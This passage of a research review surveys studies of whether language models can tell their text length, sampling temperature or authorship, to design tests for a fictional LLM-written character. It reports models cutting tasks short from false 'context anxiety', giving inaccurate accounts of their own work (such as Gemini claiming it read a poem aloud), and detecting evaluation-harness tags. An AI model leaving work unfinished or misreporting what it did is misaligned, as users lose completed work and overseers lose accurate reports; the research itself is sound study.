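An outside counter often helped models keep to a requested length. When Xiao and colleagues inserted the running token count after each sentence, Qwen3-8B's average miss fell from 52 tokens to 23, and Llama's from 109 to 34. The smaller Qwen3-4B didn't improve, missing by 58 tokens before and 61 after. These figures measure how well the models kept to a length, not how well they estimated it, but they suggest that the two larger models could use an accurate count when they had one.

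A model may also report the requested length of a text instead of the real one. *LIFEBench* (2025) asked models to write texts of a given number of words and to end with the actual word count, "rather than the instructed target". The reported counts were still closer to the target than the real lengths were, although a few models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported their lengths more accurately. If a note in Clara's story gives the maximum length as 800 tokens and she says that the story has 800 tokens, she may only be repeating the note, so the items on length need openings without such a number.

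#### The context so far

In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the item closest to Clara's. They gave three models the same 50 inputs of varying length and asked how many tokens were in the current context. With longer inputs, the models repeatedly gave the same few values, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400 tokens. The researchers suspect that these values come from token counts in the training data. GPT-5.4 came closest to the true lengths, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet tended to underestimate them. A note giving the token count partway through the input improved the estimates, especially when it was close to the question.

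A rater who saw a figure like 9,800 in a single story might be impressed, because it sounds like an instrument reading. Its weakness becomes clear only when the same figure appears in stories of quite different lengths. Fifty inputs is also a small sample, and results from three models can't establish how others would behave.

#### The context still available

Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as having built-in context awareness, meaning that it tracks how many tokens it has left. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that, in the company's programming agent, the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished as if it were near its limit, even when it had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated its remaining tokens and was "very precise about these wrong estimates". Cognition found that the model behaved normally when given a million-token window but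 allowed to use only 200,000 tokens. This is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no error figures.

Underestimating the tokens left in a given context window means overestimating the tokens used, so Sonnet 4.5 erred in the opposite direction from Claude 4.6 Sonnet in the test by Shao and colleagues. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but a researcher can't assume that all Claude characters will be wrong in the same way.

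*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied the same behaviour, which Cognition had called "context anxiety", in six models. The models solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. A puzzle with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the largest, with 12 disks, needed 4,095. All 270 problems fitted within the models' limits. A panel of language models identified the attempts in which a model wrote that the task was too much for it. The researchers also asked each model afterwards how many tokens its solution had required and divided the answer by the number it had used.

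The models' estimates were on average about 24% too high in attempts with such complaints and about 19% too low in the others. The complaints accounted for 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower in attempts with complaints, after allowing for the model and the number of disks.

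The 24% is hard to interpret because a model that gives up early uses few tokens. If it then estimates how many a full solution would have required, even a reasonable estimate will exceed the number it used. The complaints are more useful for judging fiction. These models often wrote that they were running out of room when they weren't, so a character's fear that the page is about to end doesn't show that she knows the limit. Her warnings are evidence that she does only if they come more often when the end is near.

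#### Information that models don't report

Models' internal activations seem to carry better information about the length of a coming answer than the models' own predictions do. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of four base models and their post-trained versions. Before a model had produced any tokens, the probes could predict the length of its answer, and they were more accurate for the post-trained models. When the researchers prompted the models to predict the length themselves, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most of the post-trained models did only slightly better.

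In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) found that a simple probe can also estimate how many tokens remain while a model is writing. The estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait" and began to reconsider, and fell by about 0.7 per step elsewhere. On mathematics problems, the researchers could make Llama 3.1 8B's answers longer or shorter by shifting its activations along the direction the probe had found, so activations along that direction influence the answer's length as well as reflect it.

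If Clara can't say whether the story is about to end, the model that writes her may still contain that information. A researcher with an open model can check by training a probe, a classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, on the same stories. If the probe predicts whether the story is about to end and Clara doesn't, the information is in the model but isn't reaching her dialogue. If neither can predict it, the text so far may not contain the answer, and we can learn little about Clara from her mistake.

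## Can a model tell from its own text how it was sampled?

Temperature, like length, is a fact about a particular run, but Clara can't find it by counting. Unless the prompt states the setting, the model can infer it only from the words already sampled. Two papers from 2025 tested whether models can do this, and they differ on whether success would count as introspection.

### The elephant poem

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss two kinds of self-description that Google's Gemini models produced in late 2024. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It produced six rhyming lines and a list of six steps. It wrote that it had jotted down phrases such as "wrinkled hide", pictured a herd on the savanna and "read the poem aloud several times", adjusting words until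 the poem felt right.

A model can't read aloud, and this one didn't write out any reasoning or drafts before answering. Comșa and Shanahan interpret the rest of its account charitably. "Thinking about" elephants might correspond to internal activations that represent their features. Choosing a rhyme scheme might correspond to writing the first couplet, which makes more couplets likely. They still don't consider the account introspection, because the training text is full of human writers describing how they work, and imitation of those descriptions explains the account better than any link to what happened inside the model.

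The rules for scoring Clara's explanations give a similar result. Reading aloud is a specific but wrong mechanism. The remark about rhyme is accurate, but it would be equally true of a human poet's work, so it gets no credit.

### From denial to a correct answer

Comșa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition under which a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The definition doesn't require direct or privileged access. It resembles philosophical accounts on which people understand their own minds much as they understand other people's.

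Temperature is a good test of this definition, because it has no human counterpart and the model can't simply imitate people's reports of it.

Researchers tested Gemini 1.0 Pro at sampling temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5. When they asked it to estimate its temperature without further explanation, it usually denied having one and sometimes thought the question was about body temperature. They then told it that it was a language model and had such a setting. At 0.5, the model listed the usual signs of high and low temperature in one response and correctly concluded that its own was low. It based this on its "recent responses", although the only response so far was the one it was writing. At 1.5, it rambled and gave no answer.

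Giving the model something to judge worked better. In the final prompt, Gemini had to write a short sentence about elephants, reflect on what the sentence suggested about the temperature, and answer HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH.

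Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affects the sentence's style and the model bases its report on reasoning about that style. They don't claim that such reports are usually right. Their appendix prints ten more responses at temperature 1.5. Eight end in HIGH and two in LOW, but they picked these responses to show variety, so 80% is not an accuracy rate. In one of the two mistakes, Gemini writes that elephants have "20-foot memories", calls the sentence "passably dull", drifts into near-gibberish while reflecting on it, and answers LOW. The reflection was better evidence of a high temperature than the sentence, but the prompt had asked only about the sentence.

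### The thermometer objection

Song and colleagues, whose crossed experiment was a reply to this paper, compare the temperature reports to the following case. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes the person and asks whether they have a fever. The person looks at the thermometer and answers. A correct answer describes an internal state and is causally linked to it, but few people would call it introspection, because anybody in the room could have read the thermometer.

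They instead define introspection as a process that gives a system more reliable information about its internal states than a third party without special knowledge could get using the same amount of computation or less. If a model has to write a sentence and judge its style to work out its temperature, that isn't introspection, because an outsider can ask for a sentence and judge it with no more computation. Working out the temperature from internal signals would count if an outsider could recover those signals only with a probe that took much more computation.

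This is partly a disagreement about what the word "introspection" is for. Comșa and Shanahan deliberately left out privileged access, since some philosophers doubt that even people have much of it. Song and colleagues want a definition that explains why introspection would be useful, and a report that any outside evaluator could produce adds nothing. Researchers still use both ideas. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the lightweight definition too weak, because it counts inferences a model draws from reading its own output as introspection. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, require accuracy and a causal connection, which is closer to Comșa and Shanahan's definition.

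For a test of characters, the experiment matters more than the definition, because Clara's reports can track the temperature even if she infers it from the text, as any reader could. Song and colleagues' results suggest that models may fail at this easier task too.

### Reports that follow the request

Google had withdrawn the original Gemini models by late June 2025, when Song and colleagues ran their study. Song and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with nearly the same prompt apart from the requested style and subject. They ran each combination of style, subject and temperature three times, with temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, giving 567 responses per model.

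The models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the temperature, so tracking was close to zero for both kinds of sentence. The subject mattered less than the style, but three of the four models answered HIGH more often about unicorns or murlocs than about elephants.

A strange sentence is weak evidence of a high temperature if someone asked for it. Suppose a neutral request produces a strange sentence 60% of the time at a high temperature and 10% of the time at a low one. The likelihood ratio is 6, so a reader who began at 50% should now be about 86% confident that the temperature was high. If a request for a crazy sentence produces one 98% of the time at a high temperature and 95% at a low one, the ratio is about 1.03, and the reader should only move to about 51%. The models' input included the request, but they still treated the strangeness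 as evidence of a high temperature.

This is a problem even for the lightweight definition. A model that answers HIGH after a crazy sentence at temperature 1.8 is right, but if it would also have answered HIGH at 0.2, the temperature didn't cause its answer.

Song and colleagues excluded responses without a valid HIGH or LOW verdict, which may have hidden some of the verdicts' tracking of temperature. If the excluded responses were mostly garbled text generated at high temperatures, the analysis lost the text in which the temperature was easiest to see.

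### Judging its own sentence or another model's

In their second study, Song and colleagues took the sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. All four models were given each sentence, the requested style and the subject, and classified the temperature as high or low. The researchers compared the accuracy of three classifications: a model's original classification of its own sentence, its later classification of its own sentence when presented as the work of an unnamed model, and its classification of another model's sentence.

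The models were no more accurate than chance, whether they reflected on their own sentences or judged sentences they were given. They did no better on their own sentences than on other models'. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites the result as evidence that temperature reports rely on surface cues that anyone can use.

A model that judges only by style will score at chance if half of the crazy sentences and half of the factual ones were generated at high temperature and the rest at low. It will answer HIGH to every crazy sentence and LOW to every factual one, and be right half the time. Two judges that both do this will tie at about 50%, even if either could have used other information, so the tie alone is weak evidence against privileged access. The stronger evidence is that the models didn't beat chance when judging their own sentences, which they should have done if they had reliable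 access to the temperature setting and used it.

The original verdicts were also at a disadvantage because the model produced each one at the same temperature as the sentence, up to 2, but made the later judgements at 0. At temperature 2, a model might give the wrong verdict simply because the software drew an unlikely word. The second kind of verdict, in which the model judged its own sentence again at 0, avoided this problem but showed no advantage either.

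Any model can continue another model's conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, so a model that reports on those replies may not be reporting on itself. To address this related problem, Comșa and Shanahan asked the model for the sentence and the verdict in a single response. This only partly helps, because the model would compute the same probabilities for the verdict if someone else had written the same sentence.

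A stricter comparison uses a judge that is almost the same model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. They compared each model's answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to those sentences. A model may match its own probabilities best because no other model is as similar to it. After accounting for similarity, the researchers found no extra advantage for a model judging itself, even compared with versions that differed only in their random starting point. Using a nearly identical model as the outside reader would make the test of Clara's story stricter.

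### How much the text reveals

If the temperature left too little trace in a single sentence, the models' failure would be unsurprising. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, shows that longer texts can reveal it well. The method runs a model over a finished text and finds the temperature at which the tokens in it would have been most probable:

estimated temperature = the *T* that maximises the sum over *i* of log P_T(token *i* | tokens 1 to *i* − 1)

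Here P_T is the model's probability after adjustment to temperature *T*. Suppose that at 100 points in a story the model gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the most likely word should appear at about 60 of those points. The best estimate of the temperature is 0.5 if the three words appear 78, 20 and 2 times, and close to 2 if they appear 47, 33 and 20 times.

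Mikhaylovskiy generated 200-token texts at temperatures from almost 0 to 2.4. A model's estimate of the temperature of its own texts was usually close to the real setting. Estimates failed at low temperatures, where different settings produce the same text, and drifted at high ones. Models from the same family as the one that wrote the text did better than others, and some pairings of models showed little or no relationship between estimated and real temperatures.

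The method can also estimate a temperature for human writing. Most of the collections Mikhaylovskiy tested came out close to 1, with jokes at 1.10 and Python code at 0.92. Genre therefore affects the statistical estimate too, but by much less than the difference between 0.5 and 1.5.

Whenever a model reads a story, it computes the probabilities this method needs, but it may not be able to use them to comment on temperature. If Clara could, she might do better than readers from other model families, which would meet the strictest of the three levels of success. Song and colleagues might still not call this introspection, because anyone with a copy of the model could run the same calculation with the same computing resources.

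#### A small test with stories

The only test here that used fiction is informal. A forum user called Lovre had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write 200 stories, each at a random temperature between 0.5 and 1.5, and then asked it to guess the temperature of each. The guesses correlated with the real temperatures at about 0.62. When two stories had different temperatures, GPT-4 guessed higher for the story with the higher temperature 73% of the time, or 83% if the temperatures differed by more than 0.3.

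GPT-4 did much better than the models in Song and colleagues' study. There are at least two possible reasons. A story contains far more text than a sentence, and Lovre didn't ask for different styles, so strangeness was a better guide to temperature. GPT-4 also made every guess at temperature 1, so its guesses about strange stories were no noisier than the rest. But the evidence is a forum comment about one model, and Lovre never carried out a planned comparison with human readers. The result suggests that GPT-4's guesses tracked temperature, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 had privileged access.

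### Later work

No direct replication of either temperature paper seems to have appeared by October 2026. Commercial models have become awkward to use for a replication. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) notes that Google's guide to its Gemini 3 models recommends a temperature of 1 and warns that lower values may harm performance on complex tasks. It also reports that Google retired one preview model in March 2026, so the researchers had to finish their checks with its successor. A replication that used an open model would avoid both problems.

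In 2025 Anthropic described a case in which researchers added a concept directly to Claude Opus 4.1's activations, and the model detected it before mentioning it. An earlier Claude, which researchers had altered to talk incessantly about the Golden Gate Bridge, seemed to notice only after it had brought up the bridge repeatedly. Temperature reports are like the bridge case, since the model has to see some of its output first.

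Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported this as tampering with their activations, even when instructed to distinguish tampering from the prompt's influence. Similarly, a model that takes a request for a crazy sentence as a sign of high temperature mistakes the effect of its instructions for a change in how it is running.

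Training can produce the same problem. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report the values of their own internal signals, such as the activation of a single neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but for many signals they hardly changed when the researchers replaced the value. The models had learned to predict the signal from other features that usually went with it. Including replaced values in the training largely fixed this. Setting a story's temperature at random, regardless of genre, similarly tests whether a model detects the temperature or guesses it from the genre.

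Atkinson and colleagues come closest to studying characters. They trained the largest Qwen3 model in their study to make choices for 100 fictitious people, each with randomly assigned preferences, such as Gregor Samsa's taste in washing machines, but never trained it to state those preferences. Early in training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the assigned preferences, but the preferences it stated correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. After more training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore act consistently for a character well before it can accurately describe the preferences it is acting on. But these preferences came from training, so the result doesn't show that a character could report a setting that changes with every run.

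Other studies give more support to introspection. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that leading models have privileged access to their own policies (their tendencies to respond in particular ways). *Looking Inward* (2024) reports evidence of introspection in models trained to predict their own behaviour, but those models struggled when the behaviour was a long output such as a story. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence on privileged access mixed.

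### What to expect from Clara

The table applies the two definitions, and the measure of tracking, to four kinds of report.

| Report | Lightweight introspection | Privileged access | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini claims to have read its poem aloud | No | No | No |
| A model answers HIGH after every crazy sentence | No, even when it is right | No | No |
| A model answers HIGH more often at high temperatures, with the request unchanged | Yes, when it is right because of the temperature | No, if an outsider does as well at no greater cost | Yes |
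| A model's reports follow the temperature more reliably than any outsider's equally cheap estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a story, genre plays the role of the requested style. If Clara's story is a fever dream, Song and colleagues' results suggest that she will complain of words coming too wildly at a temperature of 0.5 as well as at 1.5. In a sober country-house mystery, she may find nothing wrong at either temperature, although Lovre's result suggests that temperature might have an effect there if the text is long enough. Genre is therefore likely to have a large effect on her complaints, and temperature is likely to have a small effect, mostly in plain stories.

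This is a cautious extrapolation from single sentences written by four mid-2025 models. The models were also asked a question that named the temperature setting and offered two answers. In its first responses, Gemini denied having a temperature, which suggests that a character would rarely raise the subject unprompted. If Clara does describe how her story came about, the elephant poem suggests she may invent a writer's drafts and crossings-out.

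The researcher can improve on both studies by generating the earlier pages at different temperatures and all of Clara's replies at a single temperature. Temperatures between about 0.5 and 1.5 are the most useful, because Lovre found that GPT-4's stories were nearly identical below that range and often incoherent above it. The researcher can then use Mikhaylovskiy's method to check whether each story contains enough evidence for Clara to use.

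Lovre also suggested showing the model two stories and asking which was generated at the higher temperature. In Clara's story, these could be two letters found in the library, one from a solicitor and one from a feverish poet. The researcher tosses a coin to decide which letter to generate at temperature 0.7 and which at 1.3, then has Clara's brother ask her which writer chose words more at random. If Clara names the poet regardless of which letter was generated at the higher temperature, she is judging by style.

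## Do models recognise their own text, and does playing a character change that?

A model might recognise a page as its own even if it can't tell at what temperature it wrote it. This would give Clara direct evidence that a machine wrote the text she is continuing. Researchers have tested for self-recognition by asking models whether they wrote a text and by measuring how the text changes their next-token probabilities. The probabilities suggest much finer recognition than the models' answers do.

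### Entropy and surprise

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −sum over all tokens of P(token) · log P(token)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If a model gives one token a probability of 1, the entropy is 0. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.90 nats. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces this to 0.59, and raising it to 2 increases it to 1.04, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely tokens.

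The surprise of a token is −log P(token), so a token with probability 0.6 has a surprise of 0.51 nats and one with probability 0.1 has 2.30 nats. The average surprise equals the entropy of the model's probabilities when the sampling temperature is 1, and is lower than that at lower temperatures.

How earlier tokens were sampled affects how confidently even a base model continues a text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B continued web texts at several temperatures. Its entropy stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1, fell as the text went on at lower temperatures, and rose at a high one. A character would still have to put this effect into words, which the verbal reports of temperature suggest is much harder.

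### Lower entropy on a model's own text

The post-trained Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. These texts differ in author, subject and format, so the researchers also ran a fairer comparison. Five post-trained models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all the answers, laid out as if they were its own replies.

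Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers had simply been easier to predict, all five should have had their lowest entropy on those.

The base version of Llama showed almost no such gap, but the answers treated as its own came from the post-trained Llama, which weakens this evidence. The open model OLMo 3 provides a better test. The researchers took its 32-billion-parameter version at four stages of training and compared each stage's entropy on its own text with its entropy on other models' text.

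| Stage of training | Text in the assistant's turn | Text in the user's turn or without chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No gap | No gap |
| After training on example answers | Lower entropy on its own text | Higher entropy on its own text |
| After training on better and worse answers | Lower on its own text | Lower on its own text |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower, by a wider margin | Lower, by a wider margin |

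The effect spread beyond the assistant's turn at the same stage where Bharadwaj and Kirk found that OLMo 3's remarks about being tested became rarer. So recognising one's own text and talking about one's situation don't simply develop together. The second row shows that the format alone can reverse the result, which is another reason to run Clara's story both as plain text and in chat format.

The gap also grew with model size, from roughly zero in models with about two billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. An entropy of H nats corresponds to a choice between e^H equally likely tokens, so a gap of 0.4 nats is like having a third fewer options, and a gap of 0.1 is like having a tenth fewer. A researcher who tested Clara only on a small model could miss this effect.

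#### The effect of a persona

A persona is a character that the system prompt tells a model to play. The researchers repeated the comparison with all five models using a pirate persona, and again with all five using a scientist persona. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text, so playing a character didn't remove the effect.

They also had Llama write text as each of eight personas and read the results as each of the eight. Entropy was lower when the same persona wrote and read the text, and lowest when that persona was the default Assistant, the helpful character that post-training mostly shapes. This pattern was much weaker in the base model. A post-trained model that writes a page as the Assistant and then reads it as Clara should therefore show less of the effect than one that stays in the same role.

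#### What lowers the entropy

Part of the explanation is that unsurprising text makes a model more confident. To measure this, the researchers held a context fixed, added one token, and compared the entropy before it (H) with the entropy after it (H′). If S is the surprise of the added token, the results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The slope *a* was similar for the base and post-trained models. The constant β was close to zero for both models on web text but strongly negative for the post-trained model in chat format. When a token is exactly as surprising as expected, S equals H and only β remains, so the post-trained model's entropy falls in chat format even after an ordinary token. Shifting the model's activations towards the pattern for high surprise also raised its entropy, which suggests that the internal surprise signal helps cause the change.

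Text that departs from what the model was about to write can have a similar effect. When asked to "think of a food", the post-trained Llama chose the same food far more consistently than the base model did, and this pattern held for seven other topics. The researchers then began the model's answer with "Haggis is". Entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open request than after a request to describe haggis, as one would expect if the model had been about to discuss another food. In the base model, entropy was lower after the open request, perhaps because "Haggis is" narrowed a choice it had not yet made.

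None of this settles how a model distinguishes its own text from another's. The researchers think it may rely on style, the Assistant's habits or a comparison with earlier plans, and they suspect a mixture.

### Words the model did not choose

A prefill is text that somebody else places in a model's reply, such as "Haggis is". Llama can sometimes report one. The researchers told it there was a 50% chance of a prefill, had it answer a question, and then asked whether its reply had been prefilled.

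They then changed what the model had stored about the question without changing the text. For example, if the question was "Think of a food" and the prefill was about haggis, they waited until the answer was complete, then replaced the internal values stored for that question with those for "Describe haggis". In the five topics where the model reliably detected short prefills, it had given the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The replacement reduced this to below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The opposite replacement made the model report a prefill that didn't exist in all eight topics.

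The verdict therefore depends on whether the answer matches something the model stored while reading the question, not on the signals behind the entropy effect. When the researchers transferred only the part of the replacement along the directions for entropy and surprise, the verdict stayed the same. Transferring the remaining part had the same effect as the whole replacement.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports a similar result with Claude models. The experimenter asked for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called it an accident. When the experimenter added the concept of bread to the model's activations before the forced word, Claude Opus 4.1 called it an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason why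 bread had come to mind. Adding the concept after the word didn't have this effect.

These reports draw on internal states, but the researchers had to alter the model to separate those states from the text. In an ordinary story, a second copy of the model reading the same text would have the same states, so reports based on them would not meet the strict standard of knowing more than an outside reader could.

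#### Detection rates and hidden tags

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' answers about everyday preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. They then asked the models whether somebody else had written any of their earlier words. Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68% across three ways of inserting text that contradicted its usual preference. Balanced accuracy averages the share of insertions detected and the share of untouched answers correctly accepted, so guessing gives 50%.

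Opus 4.5 never disowned an untouched answer in this test, so it was right whenever it disowned a passage, but it missed most of the insertions. Its 68% accuracy is the average of 100% on untouched answers and about 35% on insertions.

In longer transcripts, some of the apparent recognition came from formatting tags that Inspect, a program for running evaluations, had added to messages from GPT-5.2. The tags were visible only in the raw requests. Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers removed them.

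The same thing could happen with Clara's story if the researcher assembles it from saved files. Model-generated pages might contain tags, unusual quotation marks or extra line breaks that the human-written pages lack, and Clara's suspicion would then depend on the file format. The researcher should run every page through the same cleaning program and compare the exact text that reaches the model.

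### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, gave a small model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. The model assigned "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human one in 52% to 66% of comparisons, depending on the collection of texts, and the 52% result was indistinguishable from chance. The base version scored between 48% and 50% on its own texts.

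When the two researchers instead showed the post-trained model pairs of texts, it also seemed able to tell its own writing from other models'. Much of this was because its answers tended to be longer. After they trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own text from human text, but could barely tell it from other models' text.

The model also did not use the best evidence available to it. Its own texts were more predictable to it than the human texts in all four collections, but its answers were almost unrelated to this difference. In most comparisons, it would have done better by choosing the more predictable text.

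Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, found that a model's activations contain far more information than such answers reveal. They had four models with between one and eight billion parameters write one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. A simple classifier using a model's activations separated that model's summaries from human ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, even when the model was not shown the articles. Average surprise worked nearly as well when the model had the article and the instructions, but was no better than chance without them. Asking a model about one page of a story in isolation may therefore remove much of the evidence available in context.

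The classifier compared each model only with human writers, so it may have detected machine writing in general. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a self-recognition task from earlier work, and the same doubt applies there. A model sees the original continuation of a text and one it generated, and picks the one it is more likely to have written. It can succeed by choosing whichever looks more machine-written.

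#### Ten models and each other's writing

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task. Ten models wrote 100 texts each in response to 20 prompts, including requests for stories and opinion essays. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts. The researchers did this once with texts of about 100 words and once with texts of about 500.

When each model was asked whether it had written a text, average accuracy was 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%. When the models were asked which of the ten had written a text, accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for guessing. Between 94% and 98% of these answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Telling the models which ten were involved before the yes/no question hardly helped.

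A model that scores below 90%, the accuracy of always answering "no", may still be able to recognise its own text. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 40% of its own texts and 20% of the others. Its accuracy would be 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 80% = 76%, but its rate of "yes" answers would still be 20 percentage points higher for its own texts. The weak results on naming the author don't rule out recognition either, because a model may recognise its own text but get its own name wrong. GPT-5 treated "gpt-5" as a model that didn't exist yet, and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 identified itself as Claude in half of the trials.

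The models' stated reasoning suggests that they relied on other considerations rather than the evidence. They often attributed good writing to the companies they regarded as leaders. In one case, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because it thought claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". In another, it took the phrase "not merely" as a sign of Claude, but the text was by Gemini, which used the phrase more than any other model in the study.

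#### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they set different tasks.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Say whether a text is one's own or a human's (Ackerman and Panickssery) | Somewhat better than chance after post-training |
| Separate own text from human text with a classifier on the activations (Ardoin and colleagues) | Nearly perfect |
| Say whether a text is one's own or another model's (Bai and colleagues) | Poor, with strong biases |
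| Continue own text or another model's, with no question asked (*From Simulation to Enaction*) | Lower entropy on own text in all five models |

Post-trained models can often identify a text as model-written rather than human-written. They are bad at identifying which model wrote it, even though their own probabilities differ depending on the model. A character could therefore more realistically discover that a machine wrote a text than that the same machine is also writing the character.

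### Twenty-three judges and one model

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) comes closest to testing how playing a character affects a model's recognition of its own text. G. had a single model, the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B, write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. G. then asked the model, as each persona and as the default Assistant, who had written a summary, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer "Me".

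| Judge | Writer | Average probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Librarian | 0.89 |
| Assistant | Pirate | 0.05 |
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.97 |
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.30 |
| Dragon | Poet | 0.96 |
| Poet | Dragon | 0.18 |

Personas gave their own summaries an average score of 0.78, but some also claimed summaries written by other personas (see table). These claims were not always mutual. The pirate claimed almost all of the dragon's summaries, while the dragon was doubtful about the pirate's.

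The Assistant is right to disown the pirate's text if "Me" refers to the character. If "Me" refers to the model, the correct answer is "Me" for every summary in the table, because the same Llama wrote them all. Asking Clara whether she wrote a page is ambiguous in the same way, so it is better to ask whether the page and the present dialogue come from the same source.

The Assistant's claims are also inexact when both meanings agree. Its confidence that it had written its own summaries was between 0.85 and 0.88 at temperatures up to 1, and was about as high for summaries by the base model. This result is hard to reconcile with G.'s statement that Llama can tell its own text from other language models' very accurately. The Assistant usually disclaimed human text. In a separate set of 40 summaries, its average confidence was 0.85 for its own and 0.16 for the human ones. The Assistant's claim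 to a text therefore mostly means that the text resembles what it would write.

#### The Assistant as a yardstick

The more the Assistant's entropy on a persona's summaries exceeded the persona's own entropy on them, the less the Assistant claimed to have written them (correlation −0.81 across the 22 personas). Low entropy alone isn't enough to make the model claim a text. It has very low entropy on famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence but still says it didn't write them.

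One might expect a pirate judging a dragon's summary to work the same way, by comparing how predictable the text is for a pirate and for a dragon. For the personas least like the Assistant, that comparison predicted almost nothing. Their answers depended more on this difference:

advantage = entropy of the text for the Assistant − entropy of the text for the judge

In an invented example, a boastful sentence about treasure has an entropy of 2.4 nats for the Assistant and 1.6 for the pirate, which gives the pirate an advantage of 0.8. A dull sentence about interest rates has an entropy of 1.2 for both, so the advantage is zero. The pirate therefore claims to have written the sentence about treasure but not the one about interest rates. A dragon could have written the sentence about treasure, but the pirate doesn't compare it with a dragon's style when judging who wrote it.

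G. tried each of the other personas in place of the Assistant in this formula. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant ranked among the best three of 23 candidates. G. suggests that the model runs something like a likelihood-ratio test between the character it is playing and the Assistant, because the Assistant is the one alternative it can always represent. This hypothesis is based on correlations, and a rule derived from it predicted the answers of judges left out of the calculation only moderately well (correlation 0.47).

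G. also shifted the model's activations along a direction associated with entropy. At one extreme the Assistant claimed to have written nearly every summary, and at the other it denied writing nearly every one, whether the model or a person had written it. This may not conflict with the finding that reports of prefills don't use the entropy signals, because the summaries were finished texts in the user's message, while prefills are part of the model's own reply. The shift affected both kinds of summary alike, so it changed how willing the Assistant was to claim a text, not how well it told them apart.

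### What Clara might recognise

If these results carry over to fiction, a base model's Clara may lack one source of evidence that she is machine-generated, because nothing suggests that the base model treats its own earlier pages differently from another model's. She could still respond to loops, mistakes and other signs of machine text, as GPT-3 did when it attributed a column of repeated words to GPT-2.

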